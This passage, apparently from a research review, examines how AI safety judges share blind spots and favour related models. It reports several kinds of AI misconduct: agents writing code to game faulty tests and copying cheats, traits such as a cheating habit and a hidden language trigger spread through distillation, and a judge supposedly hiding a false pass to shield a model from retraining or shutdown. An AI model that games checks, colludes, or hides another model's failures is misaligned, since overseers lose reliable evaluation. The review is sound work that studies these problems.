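Changing the programming language did very little to reduce shared failures. Shape of Code counted the joint failures within each language and got 426 for Pascal, 424 for Python and 424 for Rust. All three counts come from the same 429 cases, so at least 416 of those cases must have caused two or more programs to fail in each language. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to parts of the specification that were hard or ambiguous. For AI judges, the scoring instructions serve as the specification. If they don't make clear whether an unchecked shipment counts as a failure, judges from different developers may all score it wrongly in the same way.

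### Why hard cases are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had explained how this could happen without any copying or common training. Their idea was to give every input a difficulty, meaning the share of all the programmers who might do the job whose programs would fail on it. If two programmers work separately, the chance that both fail on a given input is its difficulty squared. Averaged over all inputs, the chance that both fail is

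(average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, separately written programs will fail together more often than if their failures were independent, because an input that makes one program fail is probably a hard one. Consistent with this, Knight and Leveson's students gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem had given them the most trouble.

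In the vaccine example, suppose the target fakes 100 temperature checks. In 80 of them the closing note is clumsy and every judge notices. In the other 20 it is convincing, and each judge has a 50% chance of missing the fake, regardless of what the other judges do. Each judge then misses 10 of the 100 on average, and two judges both miss 5 on average. If their errors were independent across all 100 checks, both would miss only 1 on average. The correlation between their errors is φ = 0.44, and it comes entirely from some notes being harder to see through than others.

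In this example, extra judges keep helping as long as one objection is enough to flag a transcript. Three judges would all miss 2.5 of the 100, and five would all miss about 0.6. Now suppose instead that no judge can detect 5 of the faked checks, and that each judge also misses 5 others at random. Each judge still misses 10, two judges still both miss slightly more than 5, and φ is nearly the same. But adding more judges would never catch the 5 that none can detect. To distinguish failures that are hard to detect from those that no judge can detect, a developer has to test three or more judges on the same failures and see whether the number they all miss keeps falling. Eckhardt and Lee had similar doubts about describing this with a single correlation figure.

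They also calculated how many more programs a voting system could need when failures aren't independent. In one example, programs failed on average twice in 10,000 cases, and the system had to fail less than once in a billion. Five programs would be enough if failures were independent, but with a plausible spread of difficulty across inputs, it took seventeen. And if more than half of all programmers would write a program that fails on some input, adding programs to a majority vote makes a wrong answer on that input more likely. The same would be true of judges voting on a transcript that most of them misread. Flagging the transcript whenever any judge objects avoids this, but it produces more false alarms.

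### Choosing evaluators that find different things hard

Eckhardt and Lee assumed all the programmers came from one pool and worked in the same general way. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered deliberately different methods, each with its own pattern of difficulty. The variance in the formula then becomes a covariance between the two patterns. If the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative and the pair fails together less often than it would if failures were independent.

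For example, a script that compares each closing note with the log would not be affected by how convincing the note was. It might instead fail on logs in an unusual format. If the fakes it missed for that reason were all clumsy ones that a judge always catches, the judge and the script would never miss the same fake.

It is hard to know in advance that two methods will perform better together than they would if their errors were independent. In their review, Littlewood and colleagues wondered whether such performance was "little more than an interesting mathematical curiosity", because no one could justify assuming it in a real project. A weaker result is more dependable. When either check in a pair can raise the alarm, using two different methods of equal quality should on average beat using one method twice, even if the two methods' errors are still positively correlated.

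A more independent pair of judges can give less protection if one of them is less accurate. Two judges from the same family that each miss 10% of failures, with an error correlation (φ) of 0.44, together miss about 5%. If one is replaced by an outside judge that misses 60% but whose errors are completely independent, the pair misses 6%. A developer choosing between an accurate judge from the same family and a less accurate outside judge needs to know both error rates as well as the correlation.

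Some evidence suggests that forced differences help in practice. *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity in a Large Population of Programs* (van der Meulen and Revilla, 2008) studied 36,123 programs written to one specification and found that pairs in different programming languages were more effective than pairs in the same language. This benefit isn't guaranteed, since the same cases caused trouble in all three languages for the AI-written programs. A difference between two evaluators is useful only if it affects what makes the failure hard to see.

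### Does shared lineage defeat redundancy?

The case against testing a model with its relatives rests on four claims:

1. Redundancy helps only where failures do not coincide.
2. Models of one family fail together.
3. They fail together on the dangerous cases.
4. No other check catches those cases.

If all four claims held without exception, adding evaluators from the target's family would give no protection where it was most needed. The argument is valid, but each claim can be only partly true, and the conclusion weakens to the extent that any of them is.

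Another judge helps with any single failure only if it catches what the others missed. Over many failures, protection declines gradually as the judges' errors become more correlated. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) illustrates the two extremes with ten safety measures that each fail 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. If their failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10% of the time, and nine of the measures add nothing. Real evaluators probably fall between these extremes. At φ = 0.39, another judge still removes more than half of the misses, so shared lineage that raises φ to that level makes redundancy less effective but still useful.

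To test whether models from one family tend to fail together because they are related, researchers have to compare φ within the family with φ across families. A high φ within the family isn't enough, because Eckhardt and Lee's result means that unrelated models will also have correlated errors whenever some cases are harder than others. If φ were 0.50 within a family and 0.45 across families, most of the correlation would come from the cases or the instructions, and using a judge from another family would reduce it only slightly. If the figures were 0.80 and 0.30, the shared family would be the main cause.

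An average φ can't show whether the shared misses include the dangerous cases. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 real failures, 10 of them dangerous, and two judges each miss 100. If both miss all 10 dangerous failures but their misses are otherwise independent, φ is only about 0.09, and the judges look almost independent. Researchers therefore have to measure joint misses on dangerous failures separately.

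Either result is plausible. Dangerous behaviour is sometimes blatant, and AI judges are better at spotting explicit harm than bad professional advice. But the failures that survive earlier testing may be the ones that everyone finds hard. In the UCLA flight-control study, the 82 faults found before the programs were accepted included one identical pair. Testing afterwards uncovered five more faults, two of which were identical. Five faults are too few to establish a pattern, though Knight and Leveson also suspected that ordinary testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones.

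Collecting enough dangerous cases is a serious obstacle. A calculation in Littlewood and colleagues' review shows that it takes about 4,600 trials without a failure to establish, with 99% confidence, that a system fails less than once in 1,000 trials. For a pair of judges, that would mean about 4,600 transcripts known to be dangerous, each caught by at least one judge. A perfect result on 65 transcripts, the size of the set that Ahlqvist and colleagues used to choose their judge, would show only that the pair misses less than about 7%. A developer can realistically hope to rule out a large blind spot shared by both judges, but not to rule out shared blind spots entirely. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by Butler and Finelli, concludes that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates required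 of life-critical software.

A single counterexample disproves the absolute claim that no other check catches these cases. The outside tester provided one by catching a serious fault in Fable 5.1, though not one of the most dangerous kind. To learn how often other checks succeed, a developer could record which check first caught each failure and whether the family's own judges had already passed it. Even a complete record would make the other checks look better than they are, because it would omit the failures that every check missed.

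## How often models make the same mistakes

A judge from another family helps only if it shares fewer errors with the target model and with the judges already in use. Several research groups have measured this overlap, mostly on tasks that have little to do with safety. They found that models from rival companies share many errors, and that the extra overlap within a family varies widely by task.

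### Picking the same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 42% of the time on Hugging Face, compared with about 13% for random guessing among the wrong options. On Helm they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

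These percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they are not values of φ. A judge that can only answer "safe" or "unsafe" has only one way to be wrong about a transcript, so the 60% can't go into the formula for joint misses. It is better read as a sign that models share particular misconceptions. Some of the agreement may come from wrong options that would tempt anyone, which the guessing baseline doesn't account for.

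On Helm, coming from the same company added only about 2 percentage points to two models' agreement, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 14 points more. Shared origins mattered more on Hugging Face, where a shared company added 7 points and a shared base architecture another 8, compared with about 5 for accuracy.

Better models make more similar mistakes. One likely reason is that weak models often guess, and their guesses differ, while a strong model tends to be wrong only where something plausible misleads it. Mistakes in the answer key would also make good models appear to err alike, because two good models would both give the right answer and be marked wrong.

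Some relationships between models are also not public. On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. A developer that used one as an outside check on the other would have gained almost nothing.

Kim and colleagues also simulated using one model to grade others by comparing their answers with its own. Each judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It often overstated accuracy more for models from its own company. Judges also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because they marked correct answers as wrong on questions they had got wrong themselves. Real safety judges read a whole transcript with scoring instructions, so these effects may be larger or smaller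 in practice. But developers often use an older model to judge a newer one, and in those cases understating a model's accuracy could matter as much as overstating it.

### Nine judges from seven families

Kohli measured φ itself, on a panel of nine judges that included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong when its answer differed from the most common human one. The average φ was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

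All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the pairs, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. In about half of the 51, the panel's wrong answer was "contradiction", although only 17% of the pairs in the set were contradictions, so the judges seem to share a tendency to give that answer. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors were independent. Unanimous answers were still more reliable than split ones, for which the majority was wrong 37% of the time.

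Kohli tested how much of the correlation came from some sentences being hard. Shuffling each judge's errors among pairs on which human annotators disagreed to a similar degree lowered the average φ to 0.06, so this kind of difficulty explains only a small part of the correlation. But this measures only difficulty for people. Some sentences may be easy for people and hard for every language model, and Eckhardt and Lee's explanation would also apply to those.

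The panel contained two same-family pairs, one from OpenAI and one from Meta. Each had a φ of about 0.44, compared with an average of 0.39 across families, but two pairs are too few to reliably estimate a difference of 0.05. The three most correlated pairs were all cross-family: Claude with Gemini at 0.60, GPT-4o with Claude at 0.59, and Mistral with DeepSeek at 0.56. Gemini and Meta's Llama 4 Scout had a φ of only 0.16. Llama 4 Scout would therefore have been a far better choice than Claude as an outside judge for Gemini, but a developer could not have known this from the company names.

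Keeping only the best judge from each family made the panel less independent. Those seven judges were worth 1.9 independent ones, compared with 2.1 for the average panel of seven drawn from the same nine. The best judges tended to fail on the same pairs, much as Kim and colleagues found with accurate models. Asking the judges to reason step by step didn't help either, as φ rose to 0.46.

Neither these language exercises nor Kohli's follow-up test, in which judges picked the better of two chatbot answers, is a safety evaluation. The human answers are also sometimes an unreliable standard. For 22 of the 51 pairs that every judge got wrong, fewer than half of the annotators had chosen the "correct" answer.

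Kohli estimates that panels of people are about twice as independent, worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent annotators. This comparison assumes that annotators are interchangeable, because Kohli simulated each human panel by drawing ten labels from the pooled answers. Colleagues who trained together, or who learned the same rule of thumb from a manager, could share errors that such a random draw would hide.

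### Why family matters more on some tasks

Balasubramanian and colleagues compared judges from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek on three tasks. The judges decided whether an online comment was toxic (toxicity), whether a passage answered a question (relevance), and whether a news summary was factually accurate (summarisation). The table gives the average coupling between pairs of judges. A coupling is zero if two judges' votes are unrelated after allowing for the true answer, and positive if the judges still tend to vote together. Couplings are on a different scale from φ.

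| Task | Anthropic pairs | Meta pairs | DeepSeek pairs | Pairs from different families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| Relevance | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Summarisation | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

On toxicity, within-family coupling was clearly higher than cross-family coupling for all three families. On relevance, the difference was small for Anthropic and Meta, and on summarisation, the DeepSeek pairs fell slightly below the cross-family figure. In their conference poster, Balasubramanian and colleagues describe within-family couplings as consistently higher, but their DeepSeek figure for summarisation contradicts this.

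This may be because toxicity is partly a matter of policy. Each company decides how much rudeness its models should tolerate and trains them accordingly, so two models from one company share a threshold. Judging whether a summary matches an article leaves less room for such choices, and a judge's mistakes there may depend mainly on how subtle the error is. Kohli's figures are consistent with this explanation. The family gap in φ was 0.05 on the sentence pairs and 0.11 when judges chose between chatbot answers, where a company's preferences matter more. The Anthropic pairs on summarisation don't fit, so policy can't be the whole explanation.

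If it is roughly right, the value of an outside judge depends on the kind of safety test. Deciding whether a piece of medical advice is too dangerous to give resembles the toxicity task, and a judge trained under another company's policy might well catch what the first judge misses. Comparing the vaccine agent's closing note with its temperature log is more like checking a summary, so a second judge from the same family might do nearly as well as an outside one, at least for some families.

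### Less correlation, nearly as many shared misses

Lowering the correlation between judges helps only if they also miss fewer failures together. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested this in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, using 15 open models from five families. They gave the models true and false claims and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. They counted how often two models accepted the same false claim.

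Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but both models in these pairs still accepted 8.9% of the false claims, compared with 9.8% for pairs within a family. With a second type of probe, the cross-family pairs did slightly worse, at 8.9% compared with 8.4% for pairs within a family.

The formula for joint misses can be used to explain why so little changed. The probes were wrong about a fifth of the time, so two of them would accept around 5% of the false claims together by chance, whatever their families. Pairing probes from different families could reduce only the overlap beyond that, which fell from 4.9% to 3.8% with the first type of probe. Joint acceptance ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs, so a developer choosing between judges like these would gain more by picking an accurate one than by picking one from a different maker.

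Pairing judges from different model families would help more if the judges were more accurate, because chance would then account for very few of the misses they share. If each judge missed only 1% of failures, lowering φ from 0.36 to 0.26 would remove about a quarter of their shared misses.

Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to prove, without knowing the right answers, that two judges share some errors. A tester gives each judge a claim and its opposite separately, such as "the agent opened the log" and "the agent did not open the log". One of the two must be false, so if both judges accept both claims, they have made the same mistake.

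The check finds only some shared errors. Across three of the datasets, typically 8% to 37% of what two models agreed on in their written answers was false, and the check could prove only 2% to 11% false. It can't detect judges that consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one, as a judge would if it always treated tidy closing notes as true.

### Measurements on safety failures

Few studies count shared failures on safety tests directly. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) comes closest, reporting how seven open models responded to 6,000 prompts. At least one model gave a harmful response to 509 of them. Among these, 159 prompts drew a harmful response from only one model, and 18 drew one from all seven. Another 43 drew harmful responses from all three of Google's Gemma models but from no Llama or Qwen model.

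More than twice as many prompts beat every Gemma model and no other model as beat all seven models. This is good evidence that a model family can have its own weaknesses. But the seven models were targets, not judges, and a model that writes a harmful answer might still recognise one in another model's transcript. A judge from outside the family would help with the 43 prompts only if Gemma models also tend to overlook the harm they produce, which the study didn't test.

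Other safety studies give less support to a strong family effect. *Manifold of Failure* (2026) compared the kinds of prompt that made five models misbehave. It found the greatest overlap between models from Meta and Mistral, while three Anthropic models overlapped with each other about as much as with models from other companies. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026), panels of three models answered medical questions. Many of the panels' high-risk errors were unanimous, both in an all-Qwen panel and in mixed panels, so agreement gave little protection against them.

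Safety judges often disagree with each other, but this doesn't show that they fail independently. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) compared seven judges and found that agreement between pairs ranged from 0.03 to 0.67, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two judges can disagree often because one is much stricter, yet both can still miss the most convincing failures. The study also treated the majority vote as the right answer, so an error made by most of the judges would count as correct. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* also measures disagreement without reference labels, so it can't identify failures that the judges all miss.

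### What better vote-counting can recover

A developer that can't find independent judges could try to allow for the dependence when it combines their votes. Balasubramanian and colleagues did this with six judges on three tasks. On toxicity, a simple majority vote was right 69% of the time, a vote weighted by each judge's estimated reliability 72%, and a method that also modelled the dependence between judges 79%. The same method raised accuracy from 80% to 90% on relevance and from 60% to 68% on summarisation.

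The method helps most when the pattern of agreement among judges depends on the true answer. Suppose judges B and C usually vote alike on safe transcripts but often split on unsafe ones. If judge A votes "safe" and B and C both vote "unsafe", a majority vote would flag the transcript. But the agreement between B and C is evidence that the transcript is safe, and this evidence can outweigh their two votes.

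Balasubramanian and colleagues show that if the judges' votes depend on one another in the same way on safe and unsafe transcripts, the best rule for combining them is a weighted vote. This can still help, because it gives less weight to judges that mostly repeat one another. But no rule can detect a failure that leaves no trace in the votes. If all six judges pass a faked temperature check exactly as they pass an honest one, the two transcripts yield the same six votes.

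The method also needed between 1,000 and 3,000 examples in these experiments. It doesn't need correct labels because it infers the true answers from the votes, but this means it could treat an error shared by most of the judges as correct.

Simpler methods worked poorly in Kohli's tests. Weighting judges by reliability closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved, even when the method was given the right answers. A rule based on the correlations closed 21% of the gap on one task but did worse than a plain majority vote on another. On three of the four tasks, the best single judge beat the whole panel, though a developer would need labelled cases to identify that judge.

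Trusted reference labels are another way to estimate how much error the judges share. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) points out that the estimate goes wrong without warning if the people who built the reference set have the same biases as the judges. The paper proposes a way to measure this shared bias, but every real panel of judges in its tests violated the method's assumptions.

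### Where shared errors come from

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each estimated the probabilities of 568 events whose outcomes were already settled. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro suggests this is because companies train their models on much of the same internet text, tune them to please human raters and build them on similar architectures.

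That figure overstates how much the models have in common. Spiro calculated each error by subtracting the outcome, 0 or 1, from the forecast. Both models' errors on a question therefore include the same outcome, which raises the correlation. Two forecasters who answered every question with about 50%, plus a little independent random noise, would have errors correlated above 0.9 without sharing any belief about the world. Better evidence of similarity is that all three models overestimated the chance of a "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

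Spiro also found that, before ChatGPT appeared, human forecasters tended to forecast too high or too low on much the same topics as the models. This suggests that the models picked up some of their errors from human writing. The comparison covers only five topics, though, so the match could be a coincidence.

Spiro did not try to separate the causes, but they should produce different patterns of error. Errors learned from shared internet text should appear in every company's models, while errors from one company's rating guidelines should appear mainly within its own model family, and mainly on questions of taste or policy. The high correlations across families and the wide family gap on toxicity would be expected if both causes were at work.

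Some shared mistakes may come from giving models the same unclear instructions, rather than from how the models were made. This could explain why, in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), ordinary language-model judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of judge.

Distillation is a more direct route to shared mistakes. A developer trains one model to imitate another's output, and the student can pick up the teacher's mistakes along with its skills. Distillation, or some other undisclosed link, might explain why text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3 make nearly identical errors. Anthropic doesn't name the other models behind its synthetic data, so outsiders can't tell which possible evaluators learned from the same teachers as Claude.

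### Traits that pass through unrelated data

An experiment by Cloud and colleagues suggests that a developer can't always prevent this by removing anything suspicious from the teacher's text. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes and repeats the experiment.

Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model that it loves cats and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They threw out any reply that contained anything except numbers, then trained a student model on the rest without showing it the instruction about cats. The student named cats as its favourite animal more often than it had before training. The researchers called this subliminal learning. In their experiments it worked when the teacher and student came from the same base model, but a preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

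Later work found the same effect with more worrying traits. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) adjusted a teacher's internal activity so that it always tried to cheat in a chess game, for instance by overwriting the board. Students trained only on this teacher's number lists tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the same model without that training. Students of teachers not adjusted to cheat did so in at most 7% of games. In another test, a student partly learned a hidden rule to answer in French when a prompt contained a woman's name, although its training data contained neither names nor French.

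The chess students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next piece of text, which carry more information than the text alone. An outsider may not be able to get these probabilities, but a developer has them for all its own models.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues trace it to LoRA, a method that saves compute by training a small add-on to the model instead of all its weights. In their tests, the effect vanished when they trained all the weights, and it usually faded when the opening instructions differed from those used in training. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, transferred a preference while training all the weights, though in a very small model. LoRA therefore can't be essential, but the effect clearly depends a great deal on the conditions.

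Tang and colleagues also found that some preferences passed between small models that did not share a base, but usually much more weakly. These models differed in their starting weights, pretraining data, size or architecture. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students named the teacher's favourite animal with a higher probability than any comparison student did, and the typical increase was 35 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and had seen their pretraining data in a different order, only 19% of students did so, and the typical increase among them was under 1 percentage point.

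Safety testing is most exposed to shared failures when an older model writes training data for a newer one with the same base and then judges the newer model. The two could come to share a tendency that no reader would find in the data. It is still a conjecture that blind spots can spread this way. In these experiments, models passed on preferences, skills and a habit of cheating, but the experiments did not test whether a judge's failure to notice something can also be passed on.

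### Cheating that spreads by example

Models can also come to share a fault while working, without any common training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents on programming problems. Each problem had one faulty test that correct code would fail. An agent could submit honest code anyway, report the faulty test, or break its instructions by writing code designed to pass it.

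Agents built on GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat had been accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. To test whether exposure was the cause, Vaid planted a single accepted cheat in the record. GPT-4.1 agents then cheated 86% of the time, up from 9%, and GPT-5.6 Terra agents cheated 58% of the time, up from 17%.

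Cheating spread even when it was caught. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, 59 cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents helped, with 12% of agents cheating three rounds after the first cheat, compared with 30% in networks without warnings.

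Claude Opus 5.5 was not susceptible and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This result may not hold for other Claude models or other settings, since Vaid cites a study in which Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

The agents were doing the work rather than judging it, but judges can influence each other too. In a mild example, the Claude reviewer of the Opus 4.8 card by default wrote nearly the same review as its predecessor. If judges can read each other's verdicts before giving their own, they could all follow one judge in accepting a tidy closing note, and φ would rise even between models from unrelated companies. Developers can prevent this by hiding the verdicts until every judge has voted. Starting each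 judge in a new conversation should also help. In Vaid's experiments, agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted cheated on the next problem 70% of the time if they stayed in the same conversation. When a new agent took over with only the first one's notes, 39% cheated, not much more than the 32% among agents that had seen no cheat.

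## Whether evaluators are biased towards models like themselves

A judge might be too lenient with a model from its own family because it shares that model's mistakes, prefers the family's writing style, or gives a false score to protect it. Researchers have looked for all three, but these causes are easy to confuse because each can produce the same undeserved pass.

### Three causes of an undeserved pass

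Suppose the vaccine agent fails to read a temperature log but writes "temperature log verified", and a judge from the same model family gives it a good score. The judge may have taken the note as proof that the agent checked the log. It may have had doubts but trusted the note because it read much like the judge's own writing. Or it may have recognised that the note was false and hidden this because it expected a bad score to get the agent retrained or shut down.

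Researchers can tell these apart by changing one thing and asking the judge again.

| Cause | What researchers change | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Shared error | They swap in another model's transcript with the same failure | The judge passes that transcript too |
| Preference for familiar style | They reword the transcript but keep every action | The score drops |
| Protection | They tell the judge that its score will have a different consequence | The score changes although the transcript hasn't |

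Rewording every transcript before judging would remove a bias towards familiar writing, but it would not stop a judge from accepting the claims in a transcript's closing notes, so the two problems also need different remedies.

### Higher scores for models that make the same mistakes

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether judges give higher scores to models that resemble them. They needed a measure of resemblance that allows for accuracy, because two good models agree on most questions even if their errors are unrelated. Their measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), is

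(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two models with those accuracies would agree if their errors were independent. For two models that each get 90% of yes-or-no questions right, it is 82%, because both are right 81% of the time and both wrong 1% of the time. If they actually agree 91% of the time, CAPA is 0.5. Here, CAPA equals the error correlation φ. On multiple-choice questions, CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gave to each option.

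Goel and colleagues had 39 models answer 8,707 difficult exam questions with and without multiple-choice options. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure how similar each model was to each of nine judges. The judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key.

Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them more, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Accuracy explained part of this, since more accurate models tended to resemble the judges more. But after the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B gave its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B a score of 71% and Llama-3.1-70B a score of 67%, although Llama had scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and Qwen2.5-7B only 41%.

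Goel and colleagues call evaluators' favouritism towards similar models affinity bias, after the tendency of human interviewers to favour candidates like themselves. But their design can't separate a preference from a shared belief. A judge without an answer key can inflate a score because it makes the same mistake as the model, as the judges simulated by Kim and colleagues did. To test whether any favouritism remains, researchers would have to give the judges the correct answers and measure the effect again.

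### How much self-preference remains

Self-preference is a judge model's tendency to score its own output, or output from its model family, higher than the quality warrants. Researchers reported it soon after they began using language models as judges. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues found that models favoured their own news summaries, and that this preference correlated with the ability to recognise them. These early tests did not establish whether the preferred answers were better. Later tests used tasks with known answers and looked only at cases where the judge's own answer was worse than the alternative.

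Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out a flaw in the later tests as well. A question the judge got wrong is probably hard for it, so it may choose a wrong answer whoever wrote it. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and asked the judge to choose again. They count only the judge's extra preference for its own wrong answer as self-preference.

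They applied this test to four earlier experiments, using 16 models. On average, the judges' uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the original methods measured, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. On a set of open-ended requests, for instance, Qwen2.5-7B gave its own inferior answers an average probability of 37.6%, but its self-preference was only 4.9 percentage points once the probability it gave other models' inferior answers was subtracted.

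Some bias remained after the correction. On the same requests, it was 9.2 points for Qwen2.5-14B, 11.9 points for Qwen2.5-32B and 22.9 points for Gemma-2-9B, while the three smallest Qwen models had none. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, that more capable judges were often no less biased. They tested 20 models on pairs of answers that two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had rated as nearly equal. Having judges compare the answers on one quality at a time, instead of giving an overall verdict, cut the bias by 31.5% on average.

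The correction by Roytburg and colleagues changes the explanation for a judge's errors more than it changes the risk those errors pose to safety testing. Qwen2.5-7B still put roughly a third of its probability on inferior answers that other models had written. A developer that replaced it to avoid favouritism would gain little unless the new judge was also better at the task.

### Whether judges favour their own family

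Two 2026 studies reach opposite conclusions about whether evaluators favour related models. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found that judges from all four open-weight families it tested (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) preferred answers from related models. The judges made 9,312 choices between answers from different families, and none assessed its own text.

Awuni and colleagues tested four judge models for bias by comparing how they judged the same answers. Each judge supported its own model's answers more than the other three judges did, by 7.6 percentage points for Qwen and Yi, 8.4 for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama. Checking only whether a judge prefers its own model's answers to other models' answers can mistake better answers for bias. By that measure, Qwen looked strongly biased and Yi almost neutral, mainly because Qwen's answers were better.

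Familiar wording may explain much of this preference. Text from a judge's own model family was about twice as predictable to it, piece by piece, as text from other families. Controlling for predictability reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. Controlling for human opinions of which answer was better barely changed it, although the two human annotators agreed on only about two-thirds of the pairs.

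Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, found no clear self-preference in 21,828 choices from an earlier experiment. In each choice, one of five models picked between two descriptions of a product, research paper or film, one written by a person and the other by one of the same five models. A model chose its own text only 1.9 points more often than the text's general appeal and the model's general habits would predict, a difference that could easily be chance. But all five models strongly preferred model-written text. They chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones 77% to 95% of the time, whereas people did so 36% of the time.

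Differences between the two designs could explain much of the disagreement. Awuni and colleagues made model families compete with each other, while every choice in Żatuchin's data was between a model and a person. Żatuchin's data also included only one pair of models from the same company, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so they provide very little evidence about family preference. Sample size can't explain all of the disagreement, because Żatuchin's analysis would probably have detected a self-preference as large as the average family effect of 6.7 points that Awuni and colleagues found. The kind of task probably also matters.

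Żatuchin points to another experiment, by Tan and colleagues, in which models answering questions preferred background passages they had written themselves. Those passages repeated information already stored in the models, so it was hard to tell whether the models preferred them because they had written them or because the content matched that information.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested for self-preference with writing style removed. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each picked 20 story ideas from a fixed list of 200 and then scored every model's selections. Self-preference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and each judge's harshness, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores. This fits the idea that judges mostly respond to familiar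 wording, though choosing story ideas may also leave fewer opportunities for favouritism.

None of these experiments asked judges to score a transcript for safety. A bias of a few points could decide a close comparison between two answers, but it is unlikely to hide a blatant failure. It matters most for borderline cases, such as a closing note that could be a lie or a clerical error.

### What Anthropic's label test can't show

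Claude models judge other Claude models in Anthropic's audits, so the company has tested whether they are more lenient towards work they are told is Claude's. According to its April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave Claude graders transcripts from a weaker model, some of which included unacceptable actions such as misleading the user. It told the graders either that Claude had produced the transcript or that another developer's model had, then compared the safety scores.

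Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 scored transcripts presented as Claude's less than 0.2 points higher on a ten-point scale. For an earlier version of Mythos Preview, the difference was under 0.1 points and not statistically significant. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 showed more favouritism.

This is good evidence that the name Claude has little effect on the average score from the stronger graders. But the same weaker model wrote all the transcripts, so any preference for its style would have raised the scores under both labels, and the comparison wouldn't show it. The test also can't detect shared errors, which don't depend on the label. And rare but serious cases may barely change an average. If a judge raised one score in 80 by eight points and left the rest unchanged, the average would rise by only 0.1.

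Labels can matter more in other settings. In a study of story ideas, Chae and colleagues told their judges that a selection was either "your own selection" or the work of another language model. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label, whether or not it was true. The average difference was between 0.29 and 0.57 points on a seven-point scale, depending on the quality they were rating. Labels may sway judgments of story ideas more than judgments of whether a model has misled a user, because story ideas have no right answer.

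### Judges that change a verdict because of its consequences

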